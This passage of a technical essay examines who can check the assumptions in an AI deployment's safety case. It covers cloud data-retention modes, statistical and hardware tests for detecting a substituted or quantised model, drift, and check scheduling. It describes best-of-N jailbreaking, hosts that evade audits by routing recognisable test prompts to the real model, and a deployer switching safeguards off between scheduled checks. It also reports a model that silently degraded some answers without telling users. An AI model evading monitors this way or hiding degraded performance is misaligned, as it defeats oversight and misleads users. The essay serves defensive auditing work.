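The arrangement works much better when the deployer is a victim than when the deployer is the problem. If a thief uses a bank's credentials to attack other companies, the bank wants to know and has good reason to act. But if the health company had secretly begun using the assistant to refuse insurance, any flag would go to that same company, which would also control the storage holding the data behind the flag. A switched-off classifier or a raised temperature may produce no flag at all, because the monitoring is designed to detect misuse rather than departures from a safety case.

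Anthropic is introducing the system in phases. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention, but only for their own internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. An assistant that answers the public's questions does not seem to qualify. The temporary arrangement affects only stored data, so Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run on every request. On Bedrock, the arrangement lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, AWS will keep all traffic to the affected models for up to 30 days, and the planned customer-owned storage is meant to give eligible customers an alternative.

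### How Bedrock's retention modes work

Bedrock's modes form a scale, from the least permission to the most:

none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

In "none" mode, AWS doesn't write prompts or answers to lasting storage. In "default" mode, the model's policy applies, and AWS may keep data to prevent abuse but doesn't pass it to the provider. The "aws_review" mode adds human review by AWS. The "provider_data_share" mode used to also share data with the provider, but now has the same effect as "aws_review".

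A customer can set a mode for its whole account in one region, or for a single project. A fifth value, "inherit", leaves the decision to the next level up. Bedrock works out the mode that applies to a request as follows:

effective mode = first value other than "inherit" in (project → account → model default)

Each model also has a minimum mode, and Bedrock rejects a request if the effective mode is below it. Suppose the health company has set its account to "none" and its project to "inherit". The effective mode is "none", so a request to Fable 5.2, which requires at least "aws_review", returns an error. If the company changes the project to "aws_review", the request goes through and AWS keeps the data. AWS still keeps nothing from the same project's calls to Opus 4.8, because that model accepts "none", even though the project's setting allows retention.

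The mode therefore permits data sharing but doesn't show whether it happened. An auditor who found an account set to provider_data_share and using Fable 5 in June would have been right to conclude that Anthropic was receiving its prompts, but the same conclusion from the same setting would be wrong in November. Reconstructing what happened to a request requires the mode, the model, the region and the date.

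A cloud company can enforce a provider's condition on every request without the provider seeing any of them. For example, Anthropic requires retention and review, and AWS rejects requests that don't permit them. AWS could in principle enforce a temperature limit or a required passage in the system prompt in the same way. Its pages on retention and abuse detection don't describe such a service, so a provider that wanted one would have to negotiate it.

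### Misuse that no single request shows

Anthropic's case for storing data is that some attacks look harmless one request at a time. It gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. Suppose, for illustration, that each variation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

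1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

A filter that stops 99.9% of such prompts would still let at least one of this attacker's 500 near-copies through about two times in five. The near-copies are easy to spot when compared, but a system that doesn't retain requests after answering them can't compare them. Anthropic makes the same argument about espionage and extortion campaigns, which may be spread over many sessions and accounts.

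OpenAI agrees that an attack can be split across conversations. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described to reporters a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The companies differed over who had to hold the data. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic called its 30-day rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks", and expected it to be unpopular and perhaps costly. The system it announced a few weeks later still stores the data, but in the customer's account. The need to detect such attacks is a reason for someone to keep the requests together for a while, but not necessarily the provider.

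Storage also has limits, because an attacker who spreads the work over three months or splits it between two providers escapes any single 30-day window. Neither Anthropic's announcement of its new safeguards nor OpenAI's August preview gives a detection rate, so a safety case can cite the existence of these safeguards but can't yet quantify how much they catch.

Anthropic applies its retention rule to Covered Models, meaning models whose capabilities create a higher risk if someone misuses them. In late November, these were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, while all other Claude models stay under the customer's existing terms. Anthropic describes 30 days as a minimum, but AWS promises its Bedrock customers retention for "up to" 30 days, so data on Bedrock may be deleted sooner.

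The same stored data would also help someone check the assumption that "questions resemble the test set", which requires looking at many requests together. A company with zero data retention could only sort questions into topics as they arrived and keep the totals.

### Terms at OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft

OpenAI's API offers more arrangements than Bedrock, and they differ mainly in what OpenAI could find out later.

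| OpenAI arrangement | What happens to prompts and answers | What OpenAI can learn later |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Abuse-monitoring logs may hold them for up to 30 days | The logged content |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | The logs leave them out, but some features can store them | Only what those features store |
| Zero Data Retention | The logs leave them out, and OpenAI overrides requests to store responses | Little, apart from the exceptions |
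| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer stores them | The type and severity of an alert |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI stores them in encrypted logs | Results of automated review; staff see content only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | The flagged content, which staff may read |

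Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's new safeguards, looks for patterns across related requests. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives a narrow signal about the type of activity, while the customer gets the full alert. The signal contains only a category and a severity level, but OpenAI can use it to decide whether to act against an account, including when the customer is the suspect. To learn more, OpenAI would have to ask the customer to share the content.

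A deployment can move between these rows without the deployer choosing to, because OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after written notice. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must use one of the non-default arrangements, so OpenAI is least likely to hold the ordinary 30-day logs for European deployers with strict rules about data location.

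For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and doesn't share it with OpenAI. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic unless the customer has an exemption. An assessor with access to AWS's stored data could draw a fair sample of questions from the Fable traffic, but a sample of the flagged OpenAI traffic would overstate how often people ask dangerous questions and would miss any that the classifier failed to recognise.

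Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for models, also sell Claude, and Anthropic's policy sets some of the terms. Google Cloud customers must turn on retention before they can use a Covered Model, and the data stays in Google Cloud. On Foundry, the retention setting applies to a whole Azure subscription, Microsoft's unit of billing and access, so a customer with zero data retention has to open a separate subscription for Covered Models. On its help page, Anthropic promises that data stays with Google or Amazon when customers use their clouds, but it makes no such promise there for Microsoft. A provider or auditor who relies on Foundry records should get a written answer from Microsoft about who can read them.

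### Self-hosted weights and their licences

When a deployer downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, every request stays on those machines. The provider doesn't learn the temperature or the system prompt, and it may not know that the deployment exists. The deployer can also train the model further or remove its safeguards without telling anyone. A bank might choose this channel to keep its requests private, but that privacy also makes the deployment hard to check.

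After releasing the weights, the provider still has the licence, the legal text that states what recipients may do with them. Some licences allow almost any use, and others forbid certain purposes or attach conditions. A licence can be evidence of what deployers have agreed to, but not of what they do. The provider of a direct API can refuse a request or close an account, whereas the provider of downloaded weights has to hear about a breach from somebody else, such as an employee or a journalist, and then go to court. Even a successful case doesn't remove the copies, and a later, safer version of the model doesn't replace the old one unless the deployer installs it.

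So anyone writing a safety case for downloadable weights can't rely much on assumptions about settings or safeguards. In practice, they have to assume that some deployer will choose each possible configuration. The argument that still works is what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, because it doesn't depend on measures around the model.

Cloud providers can also host models whose weights are downloadable. Bedrock offers gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models with public weights, and AWS runs the model and can read each request. AWS exempts these models from the retention rule for OpenAI's other models, so less evidence remains afterwards. The deployer of a hosted copy also has to trust that the host is running the weights it advertises, though outsiders can examine this with statistical tests of the model's answers.

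### Naming the checker and the channel

If the health company hosted the model itself, it would have the fullest view of any party, since it could log each setting, compare the model file with the published one and keep the records as long as privacy law allowed. It could then completely check an assumption that the provider can't check at all. The company's own safety team would believe these records, but an outsider would need a reason to.

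"Checkable" is therefore an incomplete description of an assumption unless it also says who can do the checking. For the health assistant, which runs in a cloud marketplace, the entry for the temperature limit should read more like this: "The cloud company can read the temperature of every request as it arrives. The provider cannot, so it relies on the cloud company to reject values above 0.3." The second sentence describes an agreement that the provider has to make with the cloud company. Without that agreement, nobody is checking the temperature, even though the cloud company easily could.

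The entry should also include the date of the terms it relies on and how long any record is kept. If the health company moves from the marketplace to its own servers, the entry becomes wrong even though the temperature limit is still 0.3, because the cloud company no longer sees the requests. The provider then has to rely on the health company to report the temperature accurately.

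## Checking settings, system prompts and safeguards

The model's operator has the best chance of checking the four configuration rows, because it receives each request as a set of labelled fields. Anthropic's *Messages*, a reference page for its API, describes the main ones. A request specifies a model, contains the conversation as a list of messages, and may include a system prompt in a separate field. The operator can compare these fields directly with the provider's assumptions.

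### What the request records show

To check which model version answered, the operator has to read the response as well as the request, because safeguards like Fable 5's can pass a request to an older model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically and notify the user, while the API by default refuses the request and gives a reason. API developers can ask for an older model to step in automatically instead, and the response then records the switch.

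Developers can also write the retry into their own software, so that it sends a second request to a different model. An operator who searches the records only for the tested model's name would miss that request, so the check has to cover every request the account sends.

How often these switches happen depends on the subject. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved none. But when Anthropic ran the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, 20.9% of trials hit a refusal, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each one. Switches might also be more frequent than average in an assistant that discusses medicines.

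The assumption in the temperature row, which looked like the safest of the four, holds only if the service applies the value the deployer sends. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many different hosts, tells customers in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and that the setting has no effect. A deployer's log could therefore show a temperature of 0.3 for every request even though the model never used it.

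AWS's *Claude Fable 5* is stricter and requires the temperature to be 1.0 or absent. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same rule for the next version. The health assistant couldn't run on either model at 0.3, so the provider would have to repeat its tests at 1.0. After that, nobody would need to check the temperature, because the service allows only one value. On models that allow a choice, a missing temperature field means the default applies, so the check shouldn't count it as a pass.

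The emergency-referral text is easy to find in the system prompt field, but instructions elsewhere in the request are harder to check. The API labels a message "user" based on where the deployer's software put it, whether or not a person typed it. The health company could leave the approved system prompt untouched, and so pass a check on it, while opening every conversation with a "user" message that tells the model to keep answers short and never mention ambulances. An operator could look for identical paragraphs at the start of many people's conversations, since real users seldom type the same one, but this requires comparing messages across requests.

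A recent change makes it harder to alter instructions partway through a conversation. Some Claude models return their reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the deployer's software sends back with each new turn. According to an Anthropic help page, the API now returns an error for affected accounts if someone has modified the system prompt, the tools or the messages that came before such a block. The deployer can still drop the block and continue the conversation, and the rule doesn't restrict what the original instructions say.

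The classifier row is the hardest to check from responses. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request produces a response with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". The model's own refusals have the same stop reason, and the category shows which classifier acted, according to Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5. If a month passes without a classifier refusal, either the classifier was off or nobody asked anything dangerous. The operator can find out which by reading its own configuration. Someone who sees only the responses could send a question that should trigger the classifier, using the same account and settings as the health assistant. A classifier refusal would show that the classifier was on for that request.

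All these records cover only what passes through the API. The health company's software could remove the ambulance advice from an answer or translate it badly, and the log would still show the model's original words. Detecting such changes requires using the product as a customer would and comparing the answers on screen with those in the log.

### When nobody can trust the record

The host writes the model name that appears in a response and knows whether it is true. An outside reviewer doesn't know, and neither does a provider whose model runs on someone else's servers.

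Hosts have a reason to cheat, because a smaller model costs less to run. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes the answers that a customer receives as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, R is the distribution from a cheaper model, and ε is the share of requests that the host diverts to the cheaper model. When ε is 1, the host has replaced the advertised model completely, but the substitution is much harder to notice when ε is 0.1 and only one answer in ten comes from the cheaper model.

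The paper excludes changes to temperature and similar settings from its audit because a host that charges by the amount of text earns nothing extra from them. That reasoning works for catching fraud but not for a safety case, where the wrong temperature can invalidate the provider's test results even if nobody profits from it.

The obvious ways to find out which model is answering don't work well. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them, mostly against quantized models, which store their numbers with less precision to save memory and computing. Hosts often quantize models, and this leaves a model's style almost unchanged. It still matters for the health assistant, because the provider measured the assistant's danger rate on one version of the model and the quantized copy may behave differently.

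Cai and colleagues first asked each model to identify itself 500 times. At best, the answers gave the model's family and developer. Fewer than 5% of answers about size or precision were right. A system prompt saying that the model was LLaMA, made by Meta, also misled most of the models.

The team then trained text classifiers on 10,000 samples from each version of a model. In earlier work, such classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. Between an original and its quantized copy, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

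Exam scores were no better at revealing quantization. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. A host that doesn't reveal its temperature setting can also blame a lower score on it. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because honest hosts fail too. Even with randomness switched off, answers from local copies of two small models never exactly matched those from API services over 100 prompts.

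The strongest software evidence is log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. Few hosts return them in full, and in March 2025 Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic returned none.

### How API-TAIL works

Text alone can still reveal a substitute model if the test allows for differences between honest hosts, which may use an unusual default temperature, discourage repetition, or add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that such choices shift all of a host's answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that look odd by themselves.

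The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so this method suits a provider checking a cloud company that hosts its model, or anyone if the weights are public. The auditor sends, say, 200 different prompts and collects one answer to each. They then run the advertised model locally and work through each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

For each token, the local model gives a probability, and the token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of about 6.9. Some surprise is normal, so the score for a whole answer compares the total with what the model would produce if it were writing:

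z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Suppose the expected total for an answer is 24 with a standard deviation of 5, and the actual total is 41. Then z is 3.4, so the advertised model would rarely write that answer.

The next step is temperature alignment. All these probabilities depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know, so the auditor tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. This cancels out whatever shifted the whole batch, including settings other than temperature. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and calls this count K.

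If the scores followed a normal curve exactly, only about one honest batch in four would contain even one such answer. Real settings don't behave so neatly, so the last step finds out how large K can get when everyone is honest. The auditor generates answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts and levels of precision. For each configuration c, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that 95% of them do not exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts:

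threshold = max over c of the 95th percentile of K under c

The test flags the host if K is above the threshold. In the experiments, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 odd answers out of 200.

### What API-TAIL caught and missed

Two measures of how well such a test works are its false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags an honest host, and its power, the chance that it flags a dishonest one.

Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 ordinary endpoints (addresses where a host serves a model) that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two models with public weights, through OpenRouter. The highest false-alarm rate was 0.069. Nobody inspected the servers. An endpoint counted as honest if its host's documentation and a short probe gave no reason for doubt.

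To measure power, the team mixed real answers from cheaper models into answers from the genuine one. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. It was 0.89 or higher in all six Gemma settings. The Qwen results varied much more:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 1.00 | 1.00 |
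| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an older sibling with a different design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Power in the last row stayed at zero even with 400 requests, so too few requests can't explain the result. When a quarter of all answers came from the old release, power reached only 0.07. The same release was detectable when another host served it, so the difference presumably comes from how the developer's platform runs the model.

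This blind spot matters because the health assistant's first assumption is that the tested version answers every request. A host that forgets to update some of its servers would break that assumption by answering some requests with the previous release.

The test is cheap enough to run often, at less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on one graphics chip (GPU). Frequent testing brings its own trouble, however. If a provider audited the endpoint with the 0.069 rate once a month, and the audits were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

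1 − (1 − 0.069)^12 ≈ 0.58

Most of the other endpoints had far lower rates. Even so, a provider should repeat the test after a first flag before accusing anyone.

Two earlier statistical tests had no power to detect 10% substitution once their thresholds were wide enough to accept every configuration on the list. Mei and colleagues adapted those tests themselves, and the original developers might get better results with them.

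When the team removed the five configurations with repetition penalties from that list, the false-alarm rate on short answers rose to 0.269 for the Qwen developer's own endpoint, which applies such a penalty. The list also includes reduced-precision models, so API-TAIL accepts some quantized copies by design. A pass therefore doesn't show that the host is running the model at the precision the provider tested.

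Ten more endpoints didn't count as ordinary. Eight served weights in FP4-class formats, which use about four bits per number, six ignored the temperature setting, and two injected their own system prompt. Some did more than one of these. On short answers, API-TAIL flagged nine of the ten in at most 1.3% of audits. It flagged the tenth, a Qwen endpoint with an injected system prompt, in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. On long answers, it flagged the six Gemma endpoints in this group in 2% to 53% of audits.

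Six of the 36 endpoints that the team classified ignored temperature. These are the most worrying for the health assistant, because each would have run it at a temperature chosen by the host, whatever the request specified. Mei and colleagues found them with a much simpler probe, which compares the first 16 tokens of answers to 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1. A host that applies the setting should give much more consistent answers at 0 than at 1. The probe can't confirm that a request for 0.3 runs at 0.3.

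On honest short answers requested at temperature 0.5, the temperature fitted in the alignment step averaged 0.498. But 10% model substitution raised the average to 0.567, so an auditor who saw a raised value couldn't tell from that value alone whether the host had changed the temperature or the model.

### Closed models and hosts that spot the test

An outside reviewer can't use API-TAIL on a model like Claude, because its weights aren't public. *KBF* (2026) doesn't need them. It compares a suspect reseller with the developer's official API, using the limits of each model's knowledge as a fingerprint. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and flagged none of 16 honest controls. With only 16 controls, though, a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. The method also uses the official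 API as its reference, so it can't detect changes the developer makes to that API.

Every test of this kind assumes that the host treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could exploit that assumption. It could keep a list of well-known exam and identity questions, send any request that matched to the real model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. It could also use the cheaper model less often when a customer's requests looked like an audit. Cai and colleagues present these attacks as possibilities and did not observe a host using them.

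API-TAIL is harder to spot because its prompts come from ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, and each is sent only once. A host might still recognise the auditor's account. To avoid this, an auditor could score answers the health company had already received, since the calculation needs only the prompts and the returned text. But the health company would have to share its users' medical questions, and the auditor would have to recalibrate the threshold for such prompts.

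Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a way to check whether a cooperating host is running the model it advertises. Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside each answer. Before launch, an auditor gives each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes its summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor counts those words in a published summary and checks whether the count fits the advertised model.

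The method reliably distinguished models of different families and sizes while barely affecting the answers, but its limits are serious for a safety case. If the host produces summaries and answers separately, it can pair a genuine summary with a substitute's answer. The main test also doesn't treat a quantized copy as a different model, and the signal weakens if the host rewrites the summaries heavily.

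### Hardware attestation

Some chips can provide hardware attestation, a signed statement of which software the chip is running. This evidence doesn't depend on the host's honesty. The host loads the model into a part of the processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine. The chip computes a hash, a short code that changes if the loaded software or weights change, and signs it with a key that the host can't copy. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

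If the hashes match, the auditor knows which code and weights are running. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes the benefit as letting the parties "check what runs, not who runs it". A quantized copy would produce a different hash, so attestation detects a substitution that most text tests miss. It also works against hosts that behave well only when tested, provided that the customer's requests go to the attested machine.

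A hash is useful only to someone who knows what value to expect. The provider has to publish the hash of the model it tested, and the software around the model has to be open to inspection. Otherwise, the auditor learns only that some unknown program hasn't changed. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

Attestation doesn't cover the contents of each request. The right model can run on the right chip while the health company sends a temperature of 0.9 and a system prompt without the ambulance advice. The attested software could include a rule that rejects such requests. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a similar design, in which a checking program stands between an AI agent and its tools, and both parties verify that program remotely before they sign. Even then, the health company could edit the answers afterwards.

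In 2025, Cai and colleagues measured how much attestation slows a small model, Llama-3-8B, on one Nvidia H100 GPU. With 64 requests running at once, attestation reduced output by about 3%, from 971 tokens per second to 943, and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output per second fell by 15%. A busy host would care most about the 3%, but a test on one chip is weak evidence about a frontier model that runs on many chips.

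Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support attestation. Cai and colleagues saw adoption as the main barrier, because a customer can't get a signed statement from a host that doesn't offer one. Someone writing a safety case should therefore ask the particular host whether it offers attestation and what the hash covers.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The methods described so far mainly detect the wrong model or the wrong settings. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that nearly all of them would have missed. The model's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology openly sent users to a weaker model, but users had no sign of when a further restriction, on work towards building frontier language models, was active. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still answered such requests, but less effectively.

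Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page system card. Simon Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog on AI, quoted the passage the day after the release. In it, Anthropic listed three methods it could use: altering the prompt, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or applying a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic expected the changes to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

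Accounts of the mechanism differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the program would default to a less capable model, but Anthropic's card is the better source on this point. Anthropic stated in the original card that Fable 5 would not switch to another model, and in the revised card it describes the first version as a "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities.

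Anyone checking records could have seen a switch to Opus, because the response would have included a different model's name. With the original safeguard, Fable 5 was still answering, so a response naming Fable 5 would have been accurate, and the temperature and system prompt would have looked normal in the customer's own log.

Text tests would have struggled as well. In a random sample of 200 requests from ordinary traffic, the chance of including even one affected request is

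1 − 0.9997^200 ≈ 0.06

API-TAIL flags nothing until it has at least six odd answers, and an auditor would have to send about 20,000 such requests to expect six answers affected by the safeguard. Outsiders also lack Fable 5's weights. A company that trains language models would have encountered the safeguard more often, but would have struggled to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary poor one. Attestation would have helped only if outsiders could inspect the attested software, because a chip would have correctly reported that Anthropic's intended program, including the safeguard, was running.

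Researchers objected strongly. The Interconnects post argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is itself misaligned, and its author no longer felt able to trust Fable 5 for professional model-building. Anthropic reversed the decision and apologised on 10 June, the day after the release. From that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 or, on the API, return a reason for the refusal.

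Anthropic's explanation, which Willison also quotes, was that it originally hid the safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one to find out what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model sooner with few false positives. Anthropic reversed its choice, but other providers could still reach the same conclusion about other safeguards, and the classifier in a safety case might work better if nobody outside could detect it. The provider could confirm from its own systems that such a safeguard was on, but the deployer and any outside reviewer would have to take the provider's word for it.

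## Keeping a check valid after the deployment changes

A check describes a deployment only as it was at the time. Suppose the cloud company confirms on Monday that the health assistant's system prompt contains the emergency-referral text. On Tuesday, an engineer at the health company shortens the prompt to save money and deletes that text. The safety case still cites Monday's result, which was accurate then but doesn't apply to the current prompt. This kind of change to a deployment is called drift.

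Computer security has a much faster version of this problem, called "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger describe a program that runs with administrator rights on a shared Unix computer and saves data for an ordinary user. The program checks whether the user may write to the file /tmp/X, then opens the file of that name and writes to it. Between the two steps, the user replaces /tmp/X with a link to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file, which it never checked.

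An attacker can exploit such a flaw only if there is an interval between the check and the use, and someone untrusted can change the checked item during that interval. A program can prevent the swap by opening the file once and keeping a direct reference to it instead of looking up the name again. Model names have the same weakness as file names if the provider can later attach them to a different model, while a hash of the weights works more like the direct reference.

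MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends locking the resource before checking it and checking again after use. Shortening the time between check and use makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the flaw. The entry also suggests skipping the check before use, because it can create a "false sense of security".

AI agents can have the original flaw too, for example when someone replaces a configuration file after an agent has validated it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark of 66 user tasks to study this. They combined three defences, which were rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes, and fusing tools, but this reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

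In a deployment, the interval between check and use can last for months, and drift doesn't need an attacker.

### Who changes a deployment

Deployers can change the most, since they can edit the system prompt, raise the temperature, add documents or move to another region. Some of these changes have side effects. For example, AWS says that a Bedrock region the customer hasn't configured uses each model's default data retention setting. If the health company expanded into a second region, the records an assessor relied on in the first might not exist there.

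Providers release new model versions and also change the systems around existing ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety classifier that the company trained after Amazon researchers found a way around the old one. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. After 1 July, a deployer using Fable 5 could therefore expect more refusals, or more answers from the fallback model, without having changed anything. The assumption "the classifier is on" would still have been true, but the provider's earlier tests used the old classifier.

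A provider can also withdraw a model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone after the June export control directive because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Products that depended on the model had to switch to another one or stop running, with no time to repeat their safety tests.

Cloud companies can change their hardware, their serving software or their terms. A change of terms can invalidate part of a safety case without changing any of the model's answers, as happened when AWS stopped sharing Bedrock data with Anthropic.

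### How often to check

Suppose violations begin at random, at an average rate of λ per month, and someone checks every T months. Each violation lasts until the next check, which always finds it and leads to an immediate fix. At time t after a check, the chance that a violation has begun is 1 − e^(−λt). The average of this over the whole interval is the share of time that the deployment spends in unnoticed violation:

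share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

| Time between checks | One violation every 10 months (λ = 0.1) | One every 2 months (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| A week | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| A month | 4.8% | 21% |
| Three months | 14% | 48% |
| A year | 42% | 83% |

When λT is small, the share is roughly λT/2, because a violation starts on average halfway between two checks. To keep the share below a target s, the interval should be about 2s/λ. With λ at 0.1 and a target of 1%, this comes to 0.2 months, or about six days.

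The rate λ is hard to know in advance, and passing a year of checks doesn't narrow it down much. If twelve monthly checks find no violation, an assessor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.25 a month. At that rate, a deployment checked monthly would still be in unnoticed violation 12% of the time.

The formula also often overstates how well the checks work. API-TAIL, for example, had a power of only 0.33 in one setting. If a monthly check had that power and each result were independent, the share at λ = 0.1 would rise from 4.8% to about 20%. Slow repairs would increase it further. Violations may also cluster around software releases, which is a reason to check after every known change as well as on a schedule.

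A deployer who knows the schedule can defeat it. The health company could switch its classifier off the day after each check and on again the day before the next. Every check would pass, even though the classifier was off for most of the month. A log of when settings changed would help, if the deployer can't edit it. When a customer sets its retention mode on Bedrock, AWS's reply includes the time of the update. An assessor who saw that a setting had changed since the last check would have a reason to ask why, even if its value was back to normal.

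Random timing makes evasion harder but finds accidental violations more slowly. If checks come at completely random moments, once a month on average, the share at λ = 0.1 is

λ / (λ + 1) = 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 9.1%

This is nearly double the figure for regular monthly checks, because some gaps are long. Checking on one random day each calendar month lowers it to about 5.6%, but a deployer who notices the check then knows that no other will follow before the month ends.

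### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and a version of it answers posts on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 someone changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which largely lack evidence, in unrelated conversations.

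xAI's statement didn't give the time when the company noticed or reversed the change. Users were posting examples in public, and xAI published its explanation within about two days.

xAI already reviewed changes to the prompt, but whoever made this one bypassed the review. A program that compared the live prompt with the last approved text on every request would have caught it at the first reply, as long as the same person couldn't also alter the program. xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts. Outsiders can now read the published text, but this doesn't prove that the bot is using it.

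Similar incidents happened before and after this one. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an employee had made an unapproved change to the prompt in February, and Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

In July, the cause was an update to code upstream of the bot, which unexpectedly brought back old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before the bot went offline. A check on the stored prompt file might have passed, because the old instructions came in through the code, so the comparison has to cover the complete text that reaches the model.

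Three publicised incidents between February and July suggest a rate of about one every two months. At that rate, monthly checks alone would leave a deployment in violation about a fifth of the time. But the July incident ended within a day, and the May one apparently within two. The bot's replies were public and its errors were bizarre, so its users acted as a continuous check. The health assistant wouldn't have this protection, because its conversations are private and a patient may not recognise a slightly wrong answer about a medicine.

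### Claude's serving bugs of August 2025

The drift in Anthropic's service in 2025 was much harder to see. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's report on three faults that overlapped in August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of that model's requests. Another, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted some answers. The third, a compiler bug, affected how the system selected the next word for Claude Haiku 3.5 and lasted almost two weeks.

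Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, dates the earliest fault from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic opened an incident only in the first week of September, about four weeks after the fault began. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks didn't catch the problems right away. By late August, developers were sharing examples of worse answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some suspected Anthropic of deliberately limiting quality, which the company denied.

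A check of the request fields wouldn't have found any of these faults, because the deployer's model name and temperature could be correct in every request. Finding the routing fault would have required logging which server configuration handled each request and comparing it with the one that should have. A test like API-TAIL might have caught the corrupted answers, since the model that supposedly wrote them should assign stray characters a very low probability. The test would have had to run continuously, because the fault affected some models for only a few days.

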